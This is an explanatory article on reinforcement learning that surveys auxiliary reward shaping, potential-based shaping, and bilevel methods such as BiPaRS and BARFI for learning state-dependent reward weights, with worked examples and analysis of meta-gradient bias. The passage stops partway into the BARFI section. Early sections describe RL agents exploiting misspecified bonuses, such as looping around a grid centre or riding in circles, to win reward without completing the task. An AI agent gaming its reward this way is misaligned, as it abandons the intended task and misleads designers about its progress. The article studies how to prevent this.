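# Learning State-Dependent Weights on Auxiliary Rewards by Bilevel Optimisation

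## Auxiliary rewards, misspecification and the two-level problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward that defines a task often comes rarely, for instance only when a robot reaches its destination, so designers add auxiliary rewards to guide the agent along the way. These can encourage the wrong behaviour. An agent rewarded for approaching a goal, for example, may collect more reward by approaching it repeatedly than by reaching it. Bilevel optimisation is a way to learn how much weight to give each auxiliary reward in different situations. An inner level trains the agent on a weighted mixture of the rewards, and an outer level adjusts the weights so that the trained agent does well on the original task.

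Two papers gave this line of work its present form. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiPaRS, which learns a weight for each combination of situation and action. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduced BARFI, which learns a blend of the task's reward and the designer's hint.

### Basic concepts

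The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action; those probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy, written π_θ, gives the probability of each action in each state, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Most formulations multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more. The reward that defines the task is the primary reward, r_p, and the expected return in primary reward alone is the primary return:

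J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_p(s_t, a_t) ]

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Some algorithms, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate action values and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Others adjust the policy directly by following the policy gradient, the derivative of the expected return with respect to θ.

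One of the test tasks of Gupta and colleagues is a square grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives +100 for reaching the top right corner, which ends the episode. This reward is sparse because no other step is rewarded. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every policy it tries earns zero, so it cannot tell which policies are better. Reaching the goal by chance can take a very long time on a large grid. The designer therefore adds an auxiliary reward, r_aux, of +50 for entering the centre, which lies on the way.

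The agent receives the bonus every time it enters the centre, so it can keep collecting bonuses by stepping out and back in until the episode ends. Two entries give as much reward as reaching the goal, and reaching the goal prevents any further bonuses. When Gupta and colleagues trained REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, on the plain sum r_p + r_aux, the agent collected a great deal of auxiliary reward by looping around the centre and failed to solve the task.

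Randløv and Alstrøm described this failure in 1998, in an account quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Their agent was learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified when a policy that is optimal for r_p + r_aux may not be optimal for r_p alone. This definition adds the auxiliary reward at full weight, so a misspecified reward can become harmless at a smaller weight. For example, if the centre bonus is scaled down far enough, looping is worth less than finishing. The definition also considers only optimal policies, so it doesn't cover an auxiliary reward that leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to find.

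Good values for auxiliary rewards are hard to choose by hand. Hu and colleagues give the example of the shooter game Doom, where a designer has to put values on picking up objects, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. The designer has no guidance about which values are appropriate, and will most probably try many versions before one produces a good agent.

### Potential-based shaping

The standard safeguard comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number according to how promising it looks, and pays the agent only for the discounted change in potential from one state s to the next state s′:

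F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 50 at the centre of the grid and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99, entering the centre adds 49.5 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 50. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 49.5, and entering and then leaving adds nothing to the discounted return.

The same cancellation works for every potential and every path. Over T steps the shaping rewards add up to

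Σ_k γ^k (γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted, with the same discount, on departure, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If Φ is bounded, the last state's term vanishes as T grows; in tasks that end, the designer can set Φ to zero in terminal states. This leaves −Φ(s_0), which the agent's choices cannot affect. Every policy's return from a given start state therefore shifts by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best. According to Klassen's slides, the action values of every policy, optimal or not, also shift by −Φ(s), so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

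The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) clears up two misreadings. The first concerns loops. The theorem rules out a gain in the discounted total of shaping reward around a loop, but individual steps may still give positive shaping reward. The second concerns the converse, in which Ng and colleagues proved that any other form of added transition reward may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. Other forms can still be safe in particular environments, but only the potential-based form is safe in all of them.

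Such shaping cannot change which policy is best, but *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that in Q-learning it has the same effect on the updates as adding Φ to the initial action values. Q-learning keeps a table of action values and, after each step with reward r, moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose two such learners receive the same experience. The first starts from a table Q_0 and receives the shaping reward, while the second starts from Q_0 + Φ and receives no shaping reward. The first learner's correction contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The second learner's correction contains the same quantity because Φ(s′) is inside the maximum and Φ(s) is in the old value that the update subtracts. The two corrections are therefore equal at the first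 update and, by induction, at every later one.

The tables still differ by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for every action in a state. So any rule that chooses by comparing action values within a state, including greedy choice and the common exploration rules, picks the same actions with the same probabilities for both learners. In this setting the potential acts as an initial guess at the action values, and a bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in goal-reaching tasks, initial values that are too low can make the time to find a goal exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial when the environment is deterministic.

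Even with the ideal potential, learning is sensitive to the initial action values. *Policy invariance* recommends a potential that approximates the optimal value function, the best return achievable from each state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines the optimal value function as a potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, optimal actions have a shaped value of zero. If all the agent's estimates also start at zero, an optimal action it has tried looks no better than a bad one it hasn't. Starting the estimates slightly below zero removes the tie.

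It is less clear how far the equivalence extends. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for it unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks. Wiewiora also thought that shaping might still help in continuous state spaces, where there is no table to fill in.

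For policy-gradient methods, Gupta and colleagues proved a related result. The usual estimate of the gradient from one episode is

Σ_t ψ_t · (discounted return from step t onwards)

where ψ_t is the derivative of log π_θ(s_t, a_t) with respect to θ. Add potential-based shaping, with Φ zero at the end of the episode, and the return from step t onwards telescopes as before: it gains −Φ(s_t) and nothing else. That extra term depends on the state but not on the action the agent chose there. Averaged over the policy's own actions, ψ_t is zero, because the action probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is, and the derivative of a constant is zero. The extra term therefore drops out of the expectation, and on average shaping leaves the update exactly as it was.

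Potential-based shaping can still make individual updates noisier. It subtracts the potential, which depends only on the state, from the return. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, which is commonly used to reduce the variance of gradient estimates but does so only if it suits the returns the policy earns. Gupta and colleagues show that in a one-step task, the variance rises whenever a positive potential exceeds twice the primary reward of every available action. For example, if a logistic policy with one parameter is equally likely to choose either of two actions worth 1 and 0, a potential of ½ removes the variance of the estimate, while a potential of 3 makes it 25 times what it would be with no potential. Using the optimal value function as the potential can also raise the variance early in training, when its values are far above the returns of a poor policy.

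Potentials are also limited in what they can express. Φ depends on states, but much practical advice is about actions, such as "push in the direction you are already moving". Researchers have extended potentials to actions, but Bahrpeyma notes that such advice stays sound only if it enters through action selection rather than the reward. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a direct extension that put action advice into the reward failed outright on some tasks.

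### From optimal rewards to learned weights

Potential-based shaping preserves the task's optimal policies by restricting the form of the auxiliary reward. A separate line of work does not restrict the form, and judges a reward function by how an agent behaves after training on it.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defined this idea. For a given learning agent and distribution of environments, the optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness, where fitness is a separate measure of success. In one experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each step on which it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, many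 beat the best reward based on fitness alone.

All of those winners penalised thirst, in effect using water as an auxiliary reward, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Among hungry agents, a gap of 0.04 between the rewards for being thirsty and not being thirsty worked best, and only a narrow range around it beat the fitness-based reward. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but still scored poorly on fitness.

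Singh and colleagues found that dose by exhaustive search, which is practical for four numbers but not for a large reward function. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the search with gradient steps on the reward function during the agent's lifetime, proved convergence guarantees, and showed that the procedure generalises a standard policy-gradient method. They started from the idea that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer better by pursuing goals that differ from the designer's own. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the framework to policy-gradient agents. Their system learns an intrinsic reward and evaluates it by the task's own reward.

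Hu and colleagues assume that a designer has already written the auxiliary reward, and they learn only how much of it to use.

### The two-level problem

In symbols, let z_φ(s, a) be a weight function with parameters φ. The inner level finds the policy that maximises the weighted return, and the outer level chooses φ by the primary return of that policy:

Inner: θ(φ) = argmax over θ of E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_p(s_t, a_t) + z_φ(s_t, a_t) r_aux(s_t, a_t) ) ]

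Outer: maximise J(θ(φ)) over φ

The auxiliary reward appears only in the inner problem. In the grid, an agent that loops around the centre may earn thousands in bonuses, but its primary return is zero, so lowering the weight on the bonus can improve the outer objective. Setting the weight z to 1 everywhere gives naive shaping, which simply adds the two rewards. Setting it to 0 ignores the auxiliary reward, and a negative value penalises the behaviour that the auxiliary reward was meant to encourage.

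If the inner level always found the best policy for the reward it received, setting every auxiliary weight to zero would solve the problem, because training on r_p alone would give the best policy for r_p. Auxiliary rewards are useful because real training is finite and imperfect. Gupta and colleagues account for this by defining θ(φ) as the policy a given learning algorithm produces, whether or not it is optimal.

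Ignoring the hint may be only one of several optimal solutions, so they also add a preference among them. Their outer level adjusts the discount factor that the inner level uses and subtracts a penalty proportional to that factor. With a small discount factor the agent barely takes later rewards into account, so it can do well on the task only if the blended reward indicates good actions almost at once. The penalty therefore favours blends that give prompt and useful feedback. A reward of −1 for every step short of the goal is dense but would not qualify, because it doesn't indicate which actions lead towards the goal.

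Another choice is how finely the weights vary. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, a global weight is one number, a weight per state is 100 numbers and a weight per state-action pair is 400. In large problems, a neural network or another parameterised function replaces the table of weights. Hu and colleagues contrast their weights with those of an earlier framework, automatic successive reinforcement learning. In that framework, each auxiliary reward function has one weight, the weights must sum to one and every function is assumed to be helpful.

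For the centre bonus, a global weight has the same effect as a weight per state, because the bonus is zero outside the centre. The two differ in a variant of the grid that Gupta and colleagues also use, where the auxiliary reward favours being far from the goal in the region near the start and close to it in the region near the goal. No global weight works in both regions, because a positive weight still draws the agent towards the start, a negative one reverses the useful reward near the goal, and zero removes the reward in both. Weights per state can reverse the reward near the start and keep it near the goal.

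Weights per state-action pair go further still. Formally the centre bonus belongs to the step the agent takes while it stands in the centre, so such weights could keep the bonus for moves up and right, towards the goal, and cancel it for moves down and left. Even this would not close the loop. The agent could go up, come back and go up again, and the step back starts in a square where r_aux is zero, which no multiplier can turn into a penalty. The blend that Gupta and colleagues learn can do so, because it includes a free term as well as weights on both rewards:

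r_φ(s, a) = φ_1(s, a) + φ_2(s) r_p(s, a) + φ_3(s) r_aux(s, a)

That flexibility adds parameters, which the outer level must fit using only the primary reward. If no policy trained with nearby values of φ ever reaches the far corner of the grid, J is zero for all of those values and the outer level has no gradient to follow. The auxiliary rewards must lead the agent to the goal at least occasionally before the outer level can use the primary reward to correct them.

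Where there is something to climb, both methods climb it by gradient. By the chain rule, the outer gradient is the product of two factors:

dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ) · (dθ/dφ)

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient on the primary reward, which the agent can estimate from its own episodes. The second, the policy sensitivity, is how the trained policy would change if the weights changed slightly. Computing it exactly would require tracing the effect of φ through all of training. Hu and colleagues approximate it in several ways, chiefly by following the effect of the weights through one or more policy updates. Gupta and colleagues derive it from the condition the policy satisfies when training has converged.

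## Learning the weights by looking one or more policy updates ahead

After every policy update, Hu and colleagues estimate how the weights influenced the policy and adjust them immediately, rather than waiting for training to finish. The three versions of BiPaRS differ in how they make that estimate.

### The outer gradient

All three start from the same result, Theorem 1 of the BiPaRS paper:

dJ/dφ = E[ ∇_φ log π_θ(s, a) · Q(s, a) ]

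Here ∇_φ is the derivative with respect to φ. The average is over the states and actions that the current policy visits, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the action value counting only the primary reward.

This is the usual policy gradient with φ in place of θ, and the proof takes the same route. Let V(s) be the expected primary return from state s, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. By the product rule,

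∇_φ V(s) = Σ_a [ ∇_φ π_θ(s, a) · Q(s, a) + π_θ(s, a) · ∇_φ Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the immediate primary reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. The weights change neither the primary reward nor the transition probabilities, so ∇_φ Q(s, a) is γ times the expected ∇_φ V of the next state. The derivative at one state is therefore a term for the choice made there plus the discounted derivatives at the states that follow. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly leaves a discounted sum of ∇_φ π_θ(s, a) · Q(s, a) over all future visits, and rewriting ∇π as π · ∇ log π gives the theorem.

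The auxiliary reward affects the formula only indirectly, through ∇_φ log π_θ(s, a). This term equals ψ(s, a) · dθ/dφ, where ψ is again the derivative of log π_θ with respect to θ. How well the method works therefore depends on how well it approximates the policy sensitivity, dθ/dφ.

The theorem also assumes that the policy changes smoothly with φ. Hu and colleagues consider this reasonable because the policy results from training on the weighted reward. An exactly optimal policy can violate the assumption by switching abruptly between actions when a weight crosses a threshold. The assumption is safer for a policy produced by a finite number of gradient updates, since each update depends smoothly on the weights.

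### Three approximations of the policy sensitivity

*Explicit mapping* makes the weights an input to the policy. The policy sees the state together with z_φ(s), the weight or list of weights for that state, and the chain rule gives

∇_φ log π_θ(s, a, z) = ∇_z log π_θ(s, a, z) · ∇_φ z_φ(s)

Both factors are ordinary derivatives of neural networks. The extra input does not change the task, because for a given φ each state has exactly one list of weights.

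This derivative measures how the policy would act if its input changed while θ stayed the same. It leaves out how training on the changed reward would alter θ, which is the effect the outer level is supposed to measure. The two effects should agree if the policy has trained under many different weights and learned how to act under each. In BiPaRS, the policy trains only under the weights that the outer level produces during optimisation.

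*Meta-gradient learning* differentiates the policy update itself. Suppose the agent updates its policy from N samples:

θ′ = θ + α Σ_i ψ(s_i, a_i) · Q̃(s_i, a_i)

Here α is the step size and Q̃ is the action value in the weighted reward. If the old parameters θ count as a constant, φ affects θ′ only through Q̃:

dθ′/dφ ≈ α Σ_i ψ(s_i, a_i) · ∇_φ Q̃(s_i, a_i)

The agent can replace Q̃ by the return it actually received after the sample, a discounted sum of r_p + z_φ r_aux. Only the weight in that sum depends on φ, so

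∇_φ Q̃(s_i, a_i) ≈ Σ_t γ^t r_aux(s_t, a_t) · ∇_φ z_φ(s_t, a_t)

where the sum runs from sample i to the end of its episode. If every state-action pair has its own separate weight, an update changes only the weights of pairs that the agent visited and where the auxiliary reward was not zero. A neural network spreads what it learns to other pairs, for better or worse.

For a single global weight z, the outer gradient takes a simple form:

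dJ/dz ≈ α · ∇_θ J(θ′) · ∇_θ J_aux(θ)

J_aux is the expected return in auxiliary reward alone, and the product of the two gradients is an inner product. The weight rises if the auxiliary reward moved the policy in a direction that still raises the primary return after the update, and falls if it moved the policy the opposite way. The estimate covers only one update, so it ignores how earlier weights shaped the old parameters θ and how later updates will build on θ′.

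The one-step rule is still in use. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train a coefficient in the policy's loss, with the starting parameters fixed and separate batches of data for the inner and outer levels. *AMFT* (2025) uses it to set the balance between imitating example answers and reinforcement learning when training language models. In AMFT, the outer gradient is the inner product of a validation gradient and the difference between the two training gradients, so it needs only one gradient beyond those already computed for training.

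*Incremental meta-gradient learning* keeps the history. It stores a running estimate h of dθ/dφ, starts it at zero, and updates it along with the policy:

h′ = ( I + α Σ_i Q̃(s_i, a_i) · ∇_θ ψ(s_i, a_i) ) · h + α Σ_i ψ(s_i, a_i) · ∇_φ Q̃(s_i, a_i)

The last term is the one-step estimate from before. The first term carries the old sensitivity forward. It contains the identity matrix I, which passes h on unchanged, and a second-order term, which accounts for how the update would have changed if the policy's parameters had been slightly different.

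The recursion would cover all of training if φ stayed fixed. In practice φ changes every round, so h mixes the effects of old and current weights and is accurate only if φ changes slowly. The recursion also treats each batch of experience as fixed, so h omits how the weights affect the experience that the policy collects.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. Let n be the number of policy parameters, m the number of weight parameters and N the number of samples. Hu and colleagues put explicit mapping at O(m), so the work grows in proportion to m. Meta-gradient learning needs the product of the primary gradient and dθ′/dφ, a table with n rows and m columns. The agent can compute this product without building the table. For each sample, it takes the dot product of the two policy gradients, then scales a list of m numbers by the result. This takes O(N(n + m)) operations,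 whereas building the table would take O(Nnm). With 10,000 policy parameters and 1,000 weight parameters, that is about 11,000 operations per sample instead of 10 million.

They give the time complexity of incremental meta-gradient learning as O(Nn³), because it uses a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) for every sample. They suggest three shortcuts: approximate that matrix from products of first derivatives, use a small policy network, or drop the second-order term. Another option is to avoid building the matrix. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) explains that automatic differentiation can multiply a Hessian by a vector in time proportional to one evaluation of the loss. That paper uses the same kind of recursion to tune a learning rate, where h is a single column. With m weight parameters, the agent would need m such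 products per update, which is practical for a handful of weights but slow for a large network of them.

Meta-gradient learning needs an extra step when the policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities, because the policy update then uses the slope of Q̃ with respect to the action, which a sampled return doesn't provide. Hu and colleagues therefore borrow the idea of explicit mapping. They give the learned estimate of Q̃ the weights as an input and differentiate that estimate.

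### One round of the algorithm

Each round of BiPaRS updates the policy once and the weights once:

1. The agent runs its current policy, receives r_p + z_φ r_aux at each step, and updates its estimate of Q̃.
2. It takes one policy-gradient step on the weighted reward, from θ to θ′.
3. It computes the sensitivity h from the same samples. Explicit mapping skips this step.
4. It runs the new policy, records only the primary reward, and updates its estimate of Q.
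5. It moves φ in the direction of Σ ψ(s, a) · Q(s, a) · h, with ψ taken at θ′. Explicit mapping uses its own derivative in place of ψ · h.
6. The new policy becomes the starting point of the next round.

The second run matters because the effect of the weights can be seen only in the updated policy. Each round therefore takes two batches of experience, one for each level.

The algorithm updates the policy only one step towards the best policy for the current weights before changing the weights, so it never solves the inner problem as the two-level formulation states it. In effect, the outer level moves the weights towards values that would have made the last policy step more useful for the primary return.

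### A two-action example

A task with one decision is small enough to work through by hand. Action A earns a primary reward of 1 and no auxiliary reward, while action B earns no primary reward and an auxiliary reward of 2. The policy chooses A with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The policy starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. The weight on the auxiliary reward is z = 1, and the policy step size is 1.

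In the weighted reward, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2z. The exact inner gradient is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2z) = 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25

so θ falls to −0.25 and the agent becomes less likely to choose A. The sensitivity is the derivative of this update with respect to z:

dθ′/dz = −2p(1 − p) = −0.5

The primary return is the probability of A. Its slope at θ′ = −0.25 is about 0.246. The outer gradient is therefore 0.246 × (−0.5), or about −0.123, so the outer level lowers z.

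z keeps falling past 0, the value at which the agent ignores the misleading reward. At z = 0, the inner gradient from the same starting policy is +0.25, so θ rises to 0.25. The slope there is again 0.246 and the sensitivity is still −0.5, so the outer gradient is again −0.123 and pushes z below 0. The weighted auxiliary reward then penalises choosing B, which makes it a useful training signal. At z = −1, for example, B is worth −2 and the inner gradient is 0.75, three times what the primary reward provides on its own.

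With an outer step size of 1 as well, z drops below ½ in the fifth round, and from then on the updates favour A. In the tenth round, z drops below zero. Meanwhile the probability of A falls from 50% to 34% and then recovers to 50%, so the bad initial weight makes the agent behave worse for several rounds. Hu and colleagues also saw weights turn negative when they gave a pole-balancing agent a harmful auxiliary reward.

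The weight keeps falling because a one-step outer level favours weights that raise the primary return more in a single update. If the inner level trained to the end, every z below ½ would produce a policy that always chooses A, and every z above ½ would produce one that always chooses B. The primary return would then be flat on each side of ½, leaving no slope to follow. Looking one update ahead gives a slope everywhere, but no value at which the weight would settle. In this example, the adjustments to the weight shrink only because the policy becomes nearly certain to choose A and stops responding to training.

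Explicit mapping can get the direction wrong here. Suppose the policy chooses A with probability sigmoid(θ + wz), where z is the weight and w is the policy's learned response to it. If w starts at 0, the policy ignores z and the outer gradient is zero. At z = 0.25, the weighted reward favours A, so one training step raises both θ and w, and w becomes about 0.03. The policy now seems more likely to choose A when z is larger, and the outer gradient is about +0.008. But raising z makes B more attractive in training, and the meta-gradient is about −0.12. The outer gradient has the wrong sign because the policy was trained at only one value of z, so the change in w reflects the general shift towards A rather than the effect of changing z.

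Suppose z stays at 1 for a second update. The one-step estimate of the sensitivity is then −0.49, but the true effect of z on the policy over both updates is −0.98. The incremental version includes the history from the first update, which makes the outer gradient about −0.23 instead of −0.12. Both gradients have the right sign here, but in larger problems leaving out the history can also change the gradient's direction.

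### The bias from a short lookahead

Wu and colleagues call this problem short-horizon bias. They studied tuning learning rates and momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next) by the same kind of lookahead. Their first test used a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others. To imitate the noise of training on small batches, they computed each gradient from a copy of the bowl with a randomly shifted centre.

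After 250 steps, a schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which chose the best values for the next step each time, ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 of a well-chosen constant setting. The greedy schedule cut the learning rate early because smaller steps immediately reduce the jitter in the steep directions, but it then made hardly any progress in the shallow ones. The optimised schedule ran for about 50 steps before reducing the learning rate, despite the jitter.

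The bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues found that the greedy choice of learning rate is also the best one in the long run if there is no noise, or if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Neural networks usually have both noise and uneven curvature. Wu's group tuned a decaying learning rate for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned for 100 steps than with the one tuned for 20,000.

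Tuning the learning rate during training with a five-step lookahead had the same effect, and learning slowed badly. Using a single batch of data for the whole lookahead, to remove the noise, made the learning rates so large that training was unstable.

These experiments did not involve reward weights, so they don't show how large the bias is in BiPaRS, but there are good reasons to expect some. A reward weight acts partly as a learning rate. In the two-action example, moving z from 0 to −1 tripled the size of the policy step. An auxiliary reward that makes updates noisier but eventually leads to a better policy may also look harmful over a single update.

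Sparse rewards make the problem worse. In the grid, a suitable centre bonus might take 100 updates to bring the agent to the far corner. After one update the agent still never reaches the corner, so the outer gradient for the weight is zero despite the progress.

### Noise and longer lookahead

Looking further ahead reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured both effects on the game Snake, where an agent collects fruit on a 12-by-12 board. The outer level tuned the discount factor and three other settings of the learning algorithm. For each adjustment to these settings, the algorithm made several trial updates to the policy, differentiated through all of them, and kept only the first, so the length of the lookahead did not change how the policy trained.

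| Updates ahead | Final return | Spread of the outer gradient (one update = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, settings fixed | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mixture of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mixture of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

The returns are averages over three runs, and the one-update runs varied a lot (standard deviation 28), so the exact ranking is uncertain. The growth in noise is clear, however. In a simpler prediction task, Bonnet and colleagues removed most of the noise by averaging 256 estimates for each adjustment, and longer lookahead then gave faster learning and better results. Their remedy for the noise is a weighted average of the gradients for every lookahead length up to a maximum, with more weight on the shorter lengths. On Snake, this average kept the benefit of looking three updates ahead with about a third of the noise.

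The gradient estimate is noisy even with a single update. In the two-action example, if the agent samples one action for the policy update and one for the outer gradient, the estimate is exactly zero about 87% of the time. This happens when the agent samples A for the policy update, because A's auxiliary reward is zero, or B for the outer gradient, because B's primary reward is zero. Otherwise the estimate is −0.73, which makes the average −0.098.

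That average differs from the −0.123 computed earlier, which assumed an exact policy gradient. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference compositional bias. It arises because sampled updates produce policies scattered around the one an exact update would give, and the average slope over those policies differs from the slope at their average. The paper's bound on this bias grows with the number of updates and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes per update.

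*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn a shared starting policy, gives a newer, tighter bound on the bias from inner-level sampling. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so 100 times as much data cuts the worst-case bias by a factor of 100, compared with 10 under the older bound.

Whether −0.098 is biased depends on what the outer gradient is meant to measure. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) points out that real agents make sampled updates, so the outer gradient should measure how the weights affect a sampled update. By that standard −0.098 is correct, and −0.123 describes an agent whose updates are not sampled. This seems the better standard for tuning the weights of a working agent, and it makes the one-step estimate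 look better than its critics suggest.

The choice of standard matters more once the lookahead covers several updates, because the second-order term then enters the calculation. At the second update of the example, the exact second derivative is −0.03, while the term that incremental meta-gradient learning uses averages −0.38. Adding a constant to every reward would also change this term, even though the task would stay the same. Using the average reward as a baseline would bring the term's average to zero.

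Liu and colleagues regard this mismatch as a second source of bias, and they tested it on a problem close to BiPaRS. In small random environments, they learned a table of extra rewards using Zheng and colleagues' method and compared the estimated outer gradient with the exact one. With one policy update, plain automatic differentiation did about as well as an estimator with a corrected second-order term. With five updates, the plain estimate correlated poorly with the exact gradient, while the corrected one still correlated fairly well. This problem affects incremental meta-gradient learning but not ordinary meta-gradient learning, which has no second-order term.

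Vuorio and colleagues disagree with correcting the second-order term. They show that, for sampled updates, the plain term is right and the corrected one adds bias. They argue that multi-step estimates instead lack a term for the experience that a different policy would have collected, which they call the sampling correction. In a test where the outer level tuned two learning rates, estimates with the sampling correction settled at the same optimum as a brute-force calculation. Plain estimates without it drifted away from that optimum, as did estimates with the corrected second-order term. Incremental meta-gradient learning omits the sampling correction, so it is biased under either analysis.

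However, the sampling correction gets noisier as batches grow, because it depends on the probability of the entire batch of experience. Tang (2021) proved in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of the unbiased estimate grows in proportion to N, the number of samples in the inner update. A biased alternative has variance that shrinks as 1/N and bias that shrinks as 1/√N. Most practical methods already use some form of the biased estimate, which Tang thinks happened by accident.

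Vuorio and colleagues found that the unbiased estimate over a full run of 79 updates had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the plain one-step estimate. The one-step estimate had the lowest variance of all but was about ten times too small. A larger outer step size can correct its magnitude, but not an error in its direction. They concluded that no existing estimator was good enough to train complex outer-level functions on difficult problems, which is discouraging for a weight function with thousands of parameters.

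Evolution strategies are an alternative that avoids differentiating through updates. They perturb the outer parameters at random, train under each perturbation, and move the parameters towards the perturbations that worked. Their noise grows more slowly with the length of training, but they need more trials as the number of parameters grows, so they suit a few global weights better than a weight per state. When Vuorio and colleagues tried them on a grid task, learning was fast at first and then unstable.

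A persistent variant keeps track of earlier perturbations, so it can update the parameters after short stretches of training and still give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole run. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) proves that the estimate remains unbiased when training resumes from stored intermediate states. The paper applies the method to learning optimisation algorithms, and learning reward weights would be a new application.

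### When longer recursions go wrong

Even without sampling noise, following more updates can make the sensitivity worse before it gets better. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, analysed recursions of the same form as the one for h. They assumed that each update brings the parameters closer to their final value by at least a factor ρ below 1. Their bound on the error in the sensitivity after k updates is

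ρ^k · (initial error in the sensitivity) + k · ρ^(k−1) · Γ · (initial error in the parameters)

where Γ is a constant that depends on the problem. The factor k · ρ^(k−1) rises before it falls. With ρ = 0.99, it grows for about 100 updates. The cause is that early updates happen far from the final parameters, where the derivatives are misleading, and the recursion carries those derivatives along.

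Leaving the early updates out of the derivative reduces the problem and saves memory. Starting each round from the previous round's parameters, as BiPaRS does, also helps because the policy then begins closer to its final parameters. The proof assumes that updates are noiseless and always converge to one solution, but training a policy with neural networks guarantees neither.

*Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) found a more severe version. It compared estimated outer gradients with exact ones at 225 settings of the outer parameters, from 100 random starting points each. Short recursions agreed well with the exact gradient. Longer ones multiply more matrices together, which made the estimates less accurate and some of them several orders of magnitude too large. Dropping the Hessian terms made the estimates more stable, which gives some support to the shortcut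 for incremental meta-gradient learning that needs the least computation. But without the second-order term, nothing shrinks the old contributions to h, so h can keep growing during training.

The same analysis shows that a one-step estimate captures only part of the policy's sensitivity to φ. Suppose φ shifts each policy update by an amount C in some direction, and each update leaves a fraction ρ of the remaining distance to the solution. The effects of all the updates add up to C/(1 − ρ), while the one-step estimate contains only C. One step therefore captures half of the full sensitivity in directions where the policy learns fast (ρ = 0.5), but only 1% where it learns slowly (ρ = 0.99). This biases the one-step gradient towards whatever the policy can learn quickly.

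If the updates do converge, the limit C/(1 − ρ) depends only on the final parameters. Implicit differentiation can therefore compute it, or its matrix equivalent, from the trained policy without following each update.

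## Learning the weights by differentiating through a trained policy

BARFI, the method of Gupta and colleagues, uses implicit differentiation to calculate how a policy that has roughly stopped changing would differ if the reward had been slightly different. Implicit differentiation was already common for tuning settings such as the strength of a penalty on a network's weights. Shortly before BARFI appeared, *Learning to Self-Modify Rewards with Bi-Level Gradients* (2023) proposed using it to adapt a given reward, on the grounds that the standard methods did not scale.

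### A reward with a free term

BARFI's blend of a free term and the two weighted rewards is

r_φ(s, a) = φ_1(s, a) + φ_2(s) r_p(s, a) + φ_3(s) r_aux(s, a)

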